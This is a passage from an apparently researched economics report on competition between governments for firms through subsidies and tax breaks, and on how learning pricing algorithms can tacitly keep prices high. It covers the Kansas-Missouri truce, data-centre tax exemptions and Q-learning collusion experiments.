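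The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since a state could be restrained with its standard incentives and still bid aggressively for a car plant. But Slattery's method can't show whether states hold back in those contests, because it assumes that the runner-up bid its full valuation. If the runner-up had tacitly colluded by stopping early to avoid provoking its rivals, the method would underestimate how much it valued the plant.

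### When a state pays more than a firm is worth

So far we have assumed that each state knows what the firm is worth to it. In practice officials have to estimate this, and the state that overestimates the most is likely to win and pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. Suppose a plant is worth $100 million to whichever of five states gets it, and their estimates are $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million. If each state bids up to its estimate, the last rival drops out at $110 million and the winner pays slightly more than that. It loses about $10 million even though the estimates were right on average.

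In the 2022 draft, Slattery tested what would happen if all states overestimated firms' value by the same percentage. A 6% error wipes out the whole gain from competition. Such a small error has such a large effect because the gain was only $4.4 billion, and 6% of the $64 billion that states thought the firms were worth is about $3.8 billion. With a 35% error, states as a group pay more in subsidies than the firms are worth to them.

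This was a thought experiment, and Slattery knew of no systematic evidence that governments overestimate. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies and campaigns against many of them, sees good reasons to expect that they do. Officials often rely on job multipliers, which predict how many other local jobs each new job will create. In a 2023 post, the group cites work by Timothy Bartik and Nathan Sotherland showing that most multipliers ignore the higher wages, prices and demand for public services that a new employer brings. Accounting for these effects reduces the typical multiplier by about a quarter. The group also cites John Crompton's finding that economic impact studies tend to be too favourable because a project's supporters write them.

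Gillette (1997), in *Business Incentives, Interstate Competition, and the Commerce Clause*, is more sceptical. He accepts that the winner's curse is common in experiments and that experience only partly cures it. But stories about bad deals show only that some governments miscalculate, as private companies do too. Quaker Oats, for example, sold the drinks brand Snapple for $1.4 billion less than it had paid. Gillette thinks the case for legal limits on bidding requires evidence that governments make such mistakes systematically, and for reasons that don't apply equally to firms. He acknowledges that one such reason may be that officials can often avoid the blame for a bad deal. More accurate estimates from an AI adviser would help only if officials wanted them.

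Elections may give them a reason not to, because a new plant makes a good announcement before a vote, while much of the cost arrives later. In the 2022 draft, states whose governors could run again were willing to pay about $14 million more for a manufacturing plant than states whose governors had reached their term limit. The standard error is about $16 million, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A simpler version of the model gave $20 million to $40 million, and Slattery found no such effect for service firms. Removing the re-election effect lowers the average valuation of a manufacturer by about 6%.

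### Data centres

States now compete hardest, or at least most expensively, for data centres, the buildings full of servers that run AI and other online services. Most states offer them tax breaks, but counts differ. *Ohio calls time on data-center tax break after cost balloons* (Levy, 2026) cites the National Conference of State Legislatures' count of 38 states with a sales tax break. *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson) gives a range of 38 to 40. *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of states have some tax incentive for data centres, which would be 36 or 37.

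These breaks work differently from Foxconn's package. A state usually exempts any data centre that meets its conditions from sales tax on equipment. Texas requires an investment of at least $200 million, Virginia requires $150 million and 50 well-paid jobs, and New York has no minimum investment. Some servers last only about three years, so a $5 billion data centre could easily spend more than $1 billion a year on equipment. The state therefore keeps losing revenue long after the building opens, and the amount depends on how much equipment the companies choose to buy.

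In 2024 Ohio projected that its data centre tax exemption would cost $136 million in fiscal 2025. It cost between $1.5 billion and $1.6 billion, at least 11 times as much. That was more than the state's annual gap in school funding (Halbert, 2026, *Data center tax breaks cost Ohio schools*). Texas's exemption cost between $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022, and will cost at least $1.3 billion this year (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026, *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*). The state comptroller expects Texas to lose $3.2 billion over the next two years. Virginia's exemption costs roughly $1.6 billion a year. The state has kept it but added a tax on data centres' electricity use (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). Other states have begun to repeal or change their exemptions (Collins, 2026,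 *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*). At least 14 states don't disclose what theirs cost.

Ohio Governor Mike DeWine's office put data centre investment in the state at about $37 billion in 2024 and 2025. The exemption cost about $2.1 billion over those two years, or roughly 6% of the investment, which is close to Ohio's sales tax rate. The state therefore seems to have correctly estimated the cost of exempting each dollar of equipment but badly misjudged how much companies would spend, which suggests that its bill was not a case of the winner's curse. DeWine still considers the investment worthwhile, though he paused the break for new applicants in May 2026.

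There is also an argument that these exemptions aren't subsidies. Michel (2026), in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, writes for the Cato Institute that generally available exemptions for business inputs make the tax system more neutral. The usual reasoning is that a sales tax should fall on what consumers buy. If a company pays tax on its servers and its customers then pay tax on the service, the state taxes part of the same product twice. This is a good argument for exempting all businesses' equipment, but a weaker one for exempting only data centres'. It's weaker still if data centres must first spend $200 million to qualify, because a smaller company would still pay tax on the same server. Either way, states use these exemptions to attract firms, so the exemptions are part of fiscal competition.

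The reported costs can also overstate what a state has lost, because they include the sales tax on every exempted data centre, even any that would have gone to another state without the exemption. The state could not have collected sales tax from those. Slattery's simulation suggests that about half of subsidised firms would have chosen the same place if subsidies had been banned, but her data end in 2017, and data centres may respond differently.

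The local benefits seem modest. Hong describes a Georgia Tech study which found that opening a data centre raised employment by about 3.5% and household income by 2%, while electricity prices rose by about 5%. Research from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, also found fewer new jobs than the industry's supporters had claimed, and suggested that subsidies may matter most for the data centres that create the fewest jobs.

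Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026), in *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, argue that secretive negotiations make this worse. Officials fear missing out, so they rush into complicated deals and often accept the first offer. They also think the balance of power is shifting, because technology companies now compete with each other for the few very large sites with good power connections. A place with such a site could offer smaller subsidies and still win. A fall in subsidies there would therefore be poor evidence that governments, or their AI advisers, had started to collude.

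## When have rival governments held back together, and what made it last or fail?

The two states in the factory example could keep their offers low because each expected a bidding war if it broke the truce. Economists have applied the same reasoning to taxes on capital. In their models, governments charge a common rate as long as everyone does, but if one undercuts the others, they all go back to competing permanently. Governments that are patient and similar to each other can maintain the common rate. The models give conflicting results for governments that differ, as most real rivals do.

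### Which differences break a truce?

Cardarelli, Taugourdeau and Vidal (2002), in *A Repeated Interactions Model of Tax Competition*, found that a truce on tax rates fails when regions differ too much, and that only a central tax authority can then coordinate rates. Catenaro and Vidal (2003), in *Implicit Tax Co-ordination Under Repeated Policy Interactions*, got a similar result from a model of two countries whose governments try to maximize revenue.

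When a small country and a large one agree to charge the same tax rate on capital, capital has no tax reason to move, and the small country gets only a small share of it. If they compete, the small country sets a lower rate and attracts much more capital. The large country won't fully match the cut, because it would lose revenue on all the capital it already has. If the gap in size is wide enough, the small country collects more revenue under competition than under the agreement. The threat of competition then can't keep it in the agreement, however much it values future revenue.

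Itaya, Okamura and Yamaguchi (2007), in *Are Regional Asymmetries Detrimental to Tax Coordination in a Repeated Game Setting?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Their two regions have equal populations, and the governments care about residents' incomes. The regions differ in how much capital their residents own and how productive their firms are, so one exports capital to the other. Without cooperation, the exporter subsidises capital to raise the return its residents earn, and the importer taxes capital to lower the return it has to pay. The two policies' effects on the return cancel out, but they leave too much capital in the exporting region.

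A truce ends this waste. Suppose the exporter sends X units of capital to the other region under the truce, and both regions tax capital at t per unit. In the model's units, the truce is then worth

X²/4 − tX to the exporter, and X²/4 + tX to the importer.

The tX is the tax that the exporter's residents pay to the other region's government. With a positive tax, the exporter is therefore the more likely of the two to break the truce, and it won't accept a rate above X/4 at all. It keeps to the truce only if its discount factor is at least

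(2X + t)² / ((7X − t)(X − t)).

The threshold is 4/7, about 0.57, when t is zero. When t is 0.05, it is 1 if X is 0.2, 0.89 if X is 0.25 and 0.71 if X is 0.5. A larger difference makes the truce easier to keep because the waste grows with the square of X, while the tax the exporter pays its neighbour grows only in proportion to X.

How two governments differ matters as well as how much. A difference in size can let one of them gain from open competition, while a difference in who owns the capital can make competition worse for both.

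Most real truces also leave some governments out. Itaya, Okamura and Yamaguchi (2010), in *Partial Tax Coordination in a Repeated Game Setting*, modelled a group of regions that set a common tax rate while the rest continue to compete. All the regions are identical, and their governments maximise revenue. For ten regions, the formulas give these results:

| Regions in the truce | Extra revenue for each member | Extra revenue for each outsider | Lowest discount factor at which the truce lasts |
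|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 5.2% | 8.3% | 0.24 |
| 5 | 23% | 38% | 0.32 |
| 7 | 73% | 143% | 0.44 |

Small groups are easier to hold together, but they achieve little, and outsiders always gain more than members because they tax capital slightly less and it moves to them. This pattern is more useful than the size of the largest gains, which I would ignore because they come from cases where governments care only about revenue and capital can't leave the ten regions.

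### The truce between Kansas and Missouri

The Kansas City metropolitan area lies on both sides of the border between Kansas and Missouri, so a company can change states without its employees moving house. In the 2010s both states paid companies to do this. The cinema chain AMC moved from Kansas City, Missouri, to Leawood, Kansas, and the hospital company HCA Midwest moved its offices a few miles in the same direction. A local foundation estimated that the two states gave up about $330 million in tax revenue and gained few, if any, new jobs, according to the Johnson County Post's *Chiefs, Lockton deals signal crumbling of ‘border war’ truce*.

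Missouri offered a truce in 2014, but Kansas didn't reciprocate. In 2019 the two governors, a Democrat in Kansas and a Republican in Missouri, agreed to stop using state incentives to lure companies across the border within the Kansas City area. Missouri's legislature passed its half as a law that would expire in 2025. Kansas's half was an executive order, which didn't need the legislature's approval. The truce was explicit coordination, and KCUR's *Kansas City, Missouri, pulls out of ‘border war’ truce* reports that economists in the region believed for some time that it was working.

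In April 2024, voters in Jackson County, Missouri, rejected a sales tax that would have paid for stadiums for two professional teams, the Chiefs (American football) and the Royals (baseball). Within months, Kansas lawmakers authorised bonds for up to 70% of the cost of new stadiums on their side of the border. Missouri responded in 2025 with bonds for up to 50% of the cost, plus tax credits. Missouri's side of the truce expired at the end of August 2025, and in September the city council of Kansas City, Missouri, voted unanimously to withdraw from it.

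The Chiefs announced in December 2025 that they would move to Kansas, which will cover 60% of the cost of a $3 billion stadium. Kansas closed its offer on December 31, and the Royals missed the deadline, according to Front Office Sports. In April 2026 the Royals agreed to stay in Missouri, in a new $1.9 billion ballpark. The city will provide $600 million and the state $540 million, again about 60% of the cost. The city must also guarantee repayment of its share (Merchant, 2026, *Kansas City conjured a Royals deal without voter approval*).

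The temptation to break the truce was unusually large. Kansas's share of the Chiefs' stadium comes to about $1.8 billion, more than five times what both states together had given up in the decade before the truce. The comparison is rough, since Kansas expects new tax revenue to repay much of the debt.

Such a prize makes a truce harder to sustain, as the factory example shows. Suppose the usual plants are worth 100, but one round brings a plant worth 1,000. If both states offer 100 for it, each expects to keep 450, while a state that offers 101 keeps 899. Breaking the truce now gains 449 and still costs only 45 in each later round, so restraint lasts only if the discount factor is at least 0.91, up from 0.49.

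Kansas had even less reason to hold back than this suggests. Both teams already played in Missouri, so a truce that left them there gave Kansas nothing. If we value holding back in that round at 0 instead of 450, the threshold discount factor rises to 0.95. A state facing 5% annual interest and one contest a year has about that discount factor, so even a patient government might not have held back.

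Officials disagree about whether Kansas broke the truce. Quinton Lucas, the mayor of Kansas City, Missouri, considers the Chiefs deal a violation, but KSHB 41 reports that Kansas's governor, Laura Kelly, had said in 2022 that the truce didn't include the Chiefs. Lucas also calls it a violation that Lockton, an insurance broker, plans to move from Kansas City to Leawood with the help of a $150 million package. That package came from the city of Leawood, though, and the truce was about state incentives. If rivals don't agree on what counts as a breach, each can take what it wants and still believe it kept its word.

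Missouri's retaliation was fairly mild. The state took about a year to make a counter-offer, which was at least as much an attempt to keep the teams as a punishment. Kelly's office then told the Johnson County Post that she would stand by the truce's terms, and Lucas hoped its spirit would survive. Both sides' willingness to keep cooperating may be sensible for a region that shares one economy, but it also weakens the threat of retaliation.

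The Royals deal is harder to explain as a response to Kansas. In Slattery's auction model, the winner only has to match what the firm could get from the runner-up. Kansas had closed its offer almost four months before Missouri and the city promised $1.14 billion. Missouri and the city may have worried about bids from elsewhere, or about losing a second team so soon after the first. Missouri had passed its stadium law while Kansas was still bidding, and the law remained in force after Kansas stopped.

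### Did states collude over data centres in 2026?

In 2026 lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced bills to repeal or restrict data centre subsidies, according to *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) by CBPP, an American think tank that wants to end such subsidies. The bills passed in eight states and failed in 17. Only Maine repealed all its tax breaks for data centres. The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused theirs, and Nebraska's governor barred data centres from the state's main business incentive programme.

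Other states took smaller steps or none. Arizona paused applications for three years for its sales tax exemption, although its governor had wanted to abolish it. Texas's governor promised to work for repeal in 2027, when the legislature next meets. Virginia's governor opposed ending her state's exemption early, according to MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation.

Rivals that had outbid each other for years began to withdraw their offers within a few months, as they might in a truce. This was tacit collusion only if each state held back because it feared retaliation.

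The governors gave different reasons. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, acted after the legislature failed to pass his plan to stop data centres from raising residents' power bills. Ohio's governor wanted a committee to study the projects' economic effects first. CBPP also lists lost revenue, environmental damage and a lack of protection for local communities. None of these reasons depends on what a neighbouring state does. But politicians might not announce that they were waiting for their rivals to hold back, so their statements don't rule it out.

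Illinois's decision is better evidence. *Illinois joins Ohio in ordering pause on data center tax credits* (Roy, 2026) reports that a group of 15 unions warned the pause would send billions of dollars of investment to Indiana, Kentucky and Ohio. Ohio had just paused its own tax break, but Indiana had not. Pritzker went ahead anyway and did not make the pause conditional on Indiana following, although a state that relied on mutual restraint would have had good reason to wait.

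By November 2026, Indiana was in the position of the outsiders in the table above. It still exempted qualifying data centres from state sales tax and had granted $825 million in such exemptions since 2019. The governors or governors-elect of all four bordering states, and of nearby Wisconsin, had paused their states' exemptions or supported scaling them back, according to Inside INdiana Business' *As neighboring states sour on data centers, will Indiana cash in?* (2026).

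Yet parts of Indiana were holding back too. Gerber (2026) reports in *Several Indiana cities sour on local tax breaks for data centers* that 36 of the state's 92 counties have banned data centres or put them on hold. The governor, Mike Braun, still wants data centres in the state but says they shouldn't get local tax breaks. Randy Figg, a councillor in St. Joseph County, regrets voting for a package for an Amazon campus worth more than $11 billion. Economic development officials had indicated that Amazon would walk away without the package, but Figg now thinks that was unlikely. The package cost the county $38 million in property tax revenue in the first half of 2026 alone.

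These officials were turning down firms just as competition from neighbouring states was weakening. If Indiana had wanted only to exploit its neighbours' restraint, it would have welcomed more data centres then. Similar pressures from voters, power bills and budgets explain the behaviour on both sides of the border better than collusion does.

The factory example gives the same result without any truce. If a plant was worth 100 to each state, but higher power bills and angry voters reduce that to 40, two states that are still competing will cut their offers from about 100 to about 40. Officials also seem to have learned that they had been paying too much. Justin Ross, an economist at Indiana University, told Gerber that many local officials hadn't understood their bargaining power when the first data centres arrived.

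The next few years may provide a stronger test. If Indiana attracts many of the projects that Illinois and Ohio turn away and the two states still keep their pauses, then their restraint doesn't depend on Indiana holding back too. If they restore their tax breaks, it will be hard to tell whether they are punishing Indiana or competing for projects again.

### Agreements with someone to enforce them

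A truce needs patience and credible retaliation because nothing else stops a government from breaking it. The European Union largely avoids this problem by controlling State aid, its term for public support that favours particular firms. Member states may subsidise a company only under strict conditions and with the European Commission's approval. The Commission can order a government to recover illegal aid from the firm. A country that outbids its neighbour may therefore win nothing, since the firm knows it might have to return the money.

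Markusen (2007), in *Reining in the Competition for Capital*, concludes that the European system limits subsidy competition mainly by keeping governments from making most of the offers they otherwise would. In the United States, by contrast, she found competition almost completely uncontrolled. The European system needs a fairly large regulatory apparatus, and American experts largely agreed that a similar national system was politically very unlikely. None has appeared in the almost twenty years since.

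Some American politicians have proposed a compact instead, a formal agreement in which states promise not to use public money to lure businesses. Bryan Posthumus, a Republican leader in Michigan's House of Representatives, supports one because he thinks the present competition amounts to buying jobs from other states. He concedes that it may be "pie in the sky", according to WKAR's *House GOP No. 2*. Jeff Irwin, a Democratic state senator, said the idea had been around for about 20 years. He thinks states struggle to stop partly because some, such as Texas, rely heavily on subsidies and don't seem willing to give them up.

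The 2010 model by Itaya and colleagues suggests that the other states could go ahead without Texas and might still gain, but that Texas would gain more. This is hard to defend to voters, especially when Texas announces a new factory. A compact among a few neighbours that mostly take firms from each other seems more realistic. Kansas and Missouri had roughly that, but with no outside body to enforce it and no shared definition of a breach.

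The global minimum tax can work even if some countries don't hold back. It applies to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million and sets a minimum effective rate of 15% in each country. Suppose a subsidiary earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5%. The parent company's home country can collect the missing 10, and if it doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. The group then pays 15 in total, and the low-tax country has given up 10 in revenue to another government. Governments therefore mostly have no reason to undercut each other below 15%, even if they aren't worried about retaliation.

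In January 2026 the countries that negotiate the global minimum tax rules agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from top-up taxes charged by their home country or by third countries. The United States taxes these groups' foreign profits under its own rules instead. A country where an American group operates can still collect the missing tax through a domestic minimum tax, so the agreement hasn't collapsed. But a country that wants to attract American firms now has more reason to drop that tax, because other governments can no longer collect the full difference under the global rules. The exemption also shows that the arrangement depends heavily on large countries, which can press the others to change the terms.

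The minimum tax, like any agreement among governments to compete less, raises the question of whom it serves. ICLE, an American research group that criticises tax harmonisation, traces the tax to the OECD's 1998 campaign against "harmful tax competition". It argues that coalitions behind such policies can persist even when the policies conflict with society's wider interests. This resembles Brennan and Buchanan's worry about a cartel of governments, which remains even if the agreement is enforced effectively.

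### What a lasting truce requires

Conditions favored the truce between Kansas and Missouri. It involved only two states, their governors had made a public agreement, and each could see the other's stadium law as soon as it passed. The truce still failed when a much larger prize than usual came along. Having few rivals and visible moves helps, but it doesn't replace enforcement when a government can gain a great deal from one breach. The EU's controls work because the Commission can take away the prize, even though the EU has 27 members, far more than a tacit truce could easily hold together.

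Without an enforcer, a truce is most likely to hold when governments compete often for modest prizes. Ordinary office moves around Kansas City fit this pattern, and the truce there apparently worked for several years. A government that broke it to win one office building would have risked the savings from many later moves. The chance to win a football team comes perhaps once in a generation, so a government that breaks a truce to get one has little future restraint to lose.

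Secrecy makes a truce harder to keep, even when the prizes are small. In 2026, Minnesota lawmakers proposed banning non-disclosure agreements for subsidised projects, and Markusen's book recommends making negotiations, bids and deals public. These reforms would help voters hold officials to account, but they would also help rival governments notice and punish a higher offer. AI advisers that tracked every published deal could help governments do this too. They would do much less to protect a truce when the next prize is a stadium, unless officials had also given someone the power to block their bids.

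## How do learning pricing algorithms come to keep prices high?

Governments can hold back because officials foresee how rivals would respond if they didn't. A learning pricing algorithm may start with no information about its market, not even that it has a rival. In many simulations, pairs of these algorithms have still learned to charge well above the competitive price without exchanging messages. Most of these experiments use Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Banchio and Skrzypacz used for their auction bidders.

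### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table of estimates. Each row is a state, such as "both firms charged a high price last period", and each column is an action, such as a price to charge now. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total profit from taking action a in state s and then choosing the actions with the highest estimates, with later profit discounted by the factor d, as before.

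After each period, the algorithm updates only the entry for the state it was in and the action it took:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit this period + d × highest entry for the next state)

The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far the latest experience moves the estimate.

Suppose α is 0.15, d is 0.95 and both firms charged a high price last period. The algorithm's estimate is 6.00 for charging the high price again and 6.20 for undercutting, so it undercuts. It earns 0.41 this period, compared with 0.34 if it had kept its price high. But the rival usually answers an undercut with a low price of its own, so the highest entry for the next state is only 5.50. The new estimate for undercutting is

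0.85 × 6.20 + 0.15 × (0.41 + 0.95 × 5.50) ≈ 6.12.

After two more undercuts with the same result, the estimate falls to 5.98, and the algorithm returns to the high price. If the rival had ignored the undercut and the highest entry for the next state had been 6.20, the estimate would have risen instead. The algorithm can therefore learn to avoid price wars without having any concept of a threat.

An algorithm that always chose the price with the highest entry would learn little about the other prices. Researchers therefore make it explore, usually by having it choose a price at random some of the time, and less often as training goes on.

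### Algorithms that learned to retaliate

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms sell similar but not identical products that cost 1 to make. If one firm raises its price, it loses some of its customers but not all of them. The competitive price, meaning the one-round Nash equilibrium, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which would maximise the firms' joint profit, is about 1.93. (The profits in the example above come from this market.)

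Each algorithm chooses among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Its only input is the prices both firms charged in the previous period, so there are 225 possible states and its table has 3,375 entries.

Training takes a long time. In the main experiment, an algorithm still sets its price at random about 14% of the time after 500,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues considered training complete once neither algorithm's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods, which took between about 400,000 and several million periods, depending on the settings. One reason training is so slow, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, is that algorithms can't learn collusion while their rivals price at random, because a random rival doesn't punish anything.

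Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level. Across a wide range of settings, the algorithms' profits ended up between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment they reached 85%, or about 0.32 per period for each firm, compared with 0.22 at the competitive level. With three firms the figure fell to 64%, and with four to 56%.

High profits alone don't show that the algorithms retaliate against price cuts, so the researchers tested this directly. They took trained pairs, forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, and then let both set prices as they had learned to. In a typical case, both had been charging 1.78. In the period after the cut, the other algorithm dropped its price to about 1.54, whether the forced cut had been large or small. Prices then climbed back gradually, in most cases within five to seven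 periods. The firm forced to cut its price ended up worse off more than 95% of the time, typically losing 3–4% of its discounted profits.

After a small forced price cut, both algorithms lowered their prices even further in the next period. This fits a price war better than a simple drift back to the earlier prices. Unlike in the factory example, the retaliation was never permanent. Permanent retaliation would have trapped both firms in a price war, because an algorithm that explores will sooner or later undercut its rival by accident.

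Profits also fell when retaliation should have mattered less. With a discount factor of 0.35, the algorithms reached only 16% on the profit scale, and most of that came from the coarse list of prices. Algorithms with no memory of past prices made only modest gains.

In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) let two Q-learning firms take turns setting prices, so that each could react to its rival's current price. When they had few prices to choose from, they often settled on a high price and punished undercutting. With more prices, they increasingly fell into cycles, undercutting each other step by step until one jumped back to a high price. Average prices stayed above the competitive level. Prices at petrol stations often follow the same kind of cycle.

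### High prices without retaliation

Some algorithms keep prices high even when they can't retaliate. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found this with Q-learning algorithms that had no memory of past prices, and with others set to maximize only current profit. These algorithms could have earned more by undercutting but never learned to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call such collusion spurious in *Algorithmic collusion*, and call collusion genuine when retaliation keeps prices high.

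*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how an algorithm can miss the opportunity to profit by undercutting a rival. Suppose two firms use algorithms that can each charge a high or a low price, and both start high. Undercutting is profitable, so soon both charge the low price and earn little. The algorithms' estimates of the profit from the low price fall. Neither is charging the high price, so their estimates for it don't change and still reflect the profits from when both did. Once the low price looks worse than the high one, both algorithms return to the high price.

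An algorithm that also updated its estimates for prices it hadn't charged would learn that a high price earns nothing when the rival charges a low one. Both firms would then stay at the low price. This is probably why Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidding algorithms began to compete once they could update their estimates for every possible bid.

How long these unplanned high prices last seems to depend on how much the algorithms experiment. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) shows that algorithms without memory keep prices high only in the short run, though prices can take a long time to fall. But *Learning to Charge More* (2025) finds that Q-learning firms can lock in high prices once they stop experimenting, and derives a minimum probability that this happens.

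*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports both causes among trading algorithms in simulated financial markets. Rogelberg (2025) describes the results in *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*. In one version, the algorithms traded cautiously until a large market swing triggered aggressive trading, much as a price cut triggers retaliation. In the other, an algorithm that lost money on a risky trade avoided that kind of trade from then on, even when trading that way would have been more profitable. Because it never tried again, it couldn't find out if the first loss was just bad luck. All the algorithms made the same mistake, so they all profited from it. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

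The right remedy depends on why prices stay high. Hiding rivals' prices might stop retaliation, but it would do little about algorithms that don't look at those prices. Better learning should help algorithms that miss profitable price cuts, but it could also make retaliation more reliable.

### Could this happen outside a simulation?

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, see little reason for competition authorities to worry about self-taught collusion yet. Their objections in *Artificial Collusion* start with time: Q-learning finds collusive strategies only after so long that the firm's own objective gives those profits no weight. With a discount factor of 0.95, a profit 100 periods away counts for only about 0.6% of the same profit today, and training takes hundreds of thousands of periods. The firms must also use the same algorithm with the same settings and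 the same list of prices, and start at the same moment. Firms that coordinated this closely would probably need an explicit cartel agreement. And a firm has little reason to choose Q-learning, since the first alternative pricing rule they tried did better.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the algorithms are colluding at all. They studied algorithms that operated batteries and quickly learned to make decisions that looked collusive. They argue that imperfect exploration, rather than sophistication, could be the cause. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, add that more thorough exploration can make such algorithms compete. They also found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the ones that seem to collude, so a firm might lose money by continuing to use a seemingly collusive algorithm.

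A review, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), also reports that Q-learning algorithms stop colluding if they explore at a high enough rate. It finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

Calvano and colleagues replied to some of this with a 2023 experiment that compared two ways of exploring in a market with identical products, where the unit cost was 1 and the monopoly price was 2. Some algorithms started with unrealistically high estimates for every price and switched to another price whenever the results fell short. Others explored at random. Without memory, the algorithms that explored at random almost always ended up at 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while those that started with high estimates ended up at much higher prices. With memory and a high discount factor, the algorithms that explored at random earned more than 80%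 of monopoly profits and punished price cuts that the researchers forced.

Random exploration removed high prices only where retaliation was impossible. This is good evidence that poor exploration can't explain every case of high prices. It doesn't fully resolve the critics' objection, because exploration in this experiment eventually stopped, and a firm in a changing market might have to keep exploring.

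The reply to the objection about training time is weaker. Calvano and colleagues found that profits begin to rise long before training ends, and they suggest that firms could train their algorithms in advance. But when they paired trained algorithms with new opponents, profits fell from 85% to about 20% on their scale. The new pairs recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, but that is still thousands of periods. A government that sets one tax rate a year would need thousands of years to gather that much experience.

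Epivent and Lambin found that the algorithms punish price rises as well as price cuts. Calvano and colleagues say this is compatible with genuine collusion, although they admit that it is puzzling. It is still unexplained, but it suggests that the algorithms may have learned to react to any departure from the usual prices, without learning which departures hurt them.

### Which methods keep prices high?

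Newer methods often replace the table with a neural network. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the same values as Q-learning but trains on randomly drawn past experiences. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) directly adjusts the probability of choosing each action, in small steps. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paired identical algorithms in three markets and measured profits on the scale that Calvano and colleagues used:

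| Market | PPO | DQN | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar products | about 0% | about 10% | about 60% |
| Identical products | about 0% | about 30% | about 50% |
| Identical products, limited capacity | about 34% | about 30% | about 50% |

Deng and colleagues think Q-learning settles on high prices because it updates its table immediately after each experience, while its rival's behaviour has barely changed. DQN breaks this link by learning from a mix of old and new experiences. PPO usually ended near the competitive price, but not when each firm could serve only part of the market. The deep learning methods ran for 100,000 periods and Q-learning for a million, so longer runs might have given different results.

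The same study matched trained Q-learning algorithms, which could no longer update their tables, against new deep learning rivals. The Q-learning algorithms kept charging about 1.8, while the rivals learned to charge about 1.6 and earned more than a firm does when both charge the monopoly price. This supports the critics, since retaliation should have made such undercutting unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, had found very little scope for exploiting their own trained algorithms. One possible reason for the difference is that Deng and colleagues stopped training after a fixed time, perhaps before their algorithms had properly learned to retaliate.

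Deep learning can still lead to collusion. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes DQN algorithms that respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices and generally tolerate a price rise. Calvano and colleagues also cite work by Frick in which actor-critic algorithms, which estimate the value of each state while learning a pricing strategy, learned genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning. PPO is normally an actor-critic method too, so the type of method alone doesn't determine whether prices end up high.

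In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), algorithms were more likely to collude when they could detect and react to a rival's current price change. Adding random noise to the timing of their price updates weakened collusion.

Whether an algorithm raises prices also depends on what the people it replaces would have done. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learning with human players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can gain in the short run by defecting. With standard settings, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all 12 combinations of payoffs and discount factors tested, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. When the algorithms explored more, they did cooperate more than people, but only if both the discount factor and the reward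 for cooperation were very high.

The algorithms also cooperated in unusual ways. Some pairs cooperated only after a round in which both had defected, so they alternated between cooperation and defection and got the benefits of cooperation only half the time. (Language models, which can reason about a rival in words, may behave differently again.)

### When only one firm uses a learning algorithm

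Most of these experiments assume that both firms use learning algorithms. In *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals*, Xu studied what happens if only one does and its rival follows a fixed rule, such as "charge one step less than the other firm did last period". Xu proved that under fairly general assumptions, prices stay the same or rise if the learning firm is patient enough and its algorithm fully learns the rule. The result requires that the rival never charges more than the learning firm and never responds to a price rise with a cut.

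Two firms that both follow the undercutting rule drive each other down to the competitive price. But a learning algorithm can discover that a rival using the rule will also follow it back up, staying one step below its price. In Xu's simulations, the algorithm raised its price to the monopoly level. It kept many of its customers because the products weren't identical, and reached 84% on the profit scale. The rival, which did no learning, reached 115%, more than it would have earned if both had charged the monopoly price.

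A firm that expects its rival to adopt a learning algorithm may therefore do better by keeping its simple rule. When both firms adopted learning algorithms in Xu's simulations, prices still ended up above the competitive level, but they could be higher or lower than when only one firm did.

A learning algorithm's effect on prices depends heavily on how its rival behaved before it arrived. Xu's learning algorithm mostly faced rivals whose rules had kept prices low, and it led them to raise prices. The deep learning algorithms in Deng and colleagues' study faced a rival that was already charging a high price, and they undercut it.

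### German petrol stations

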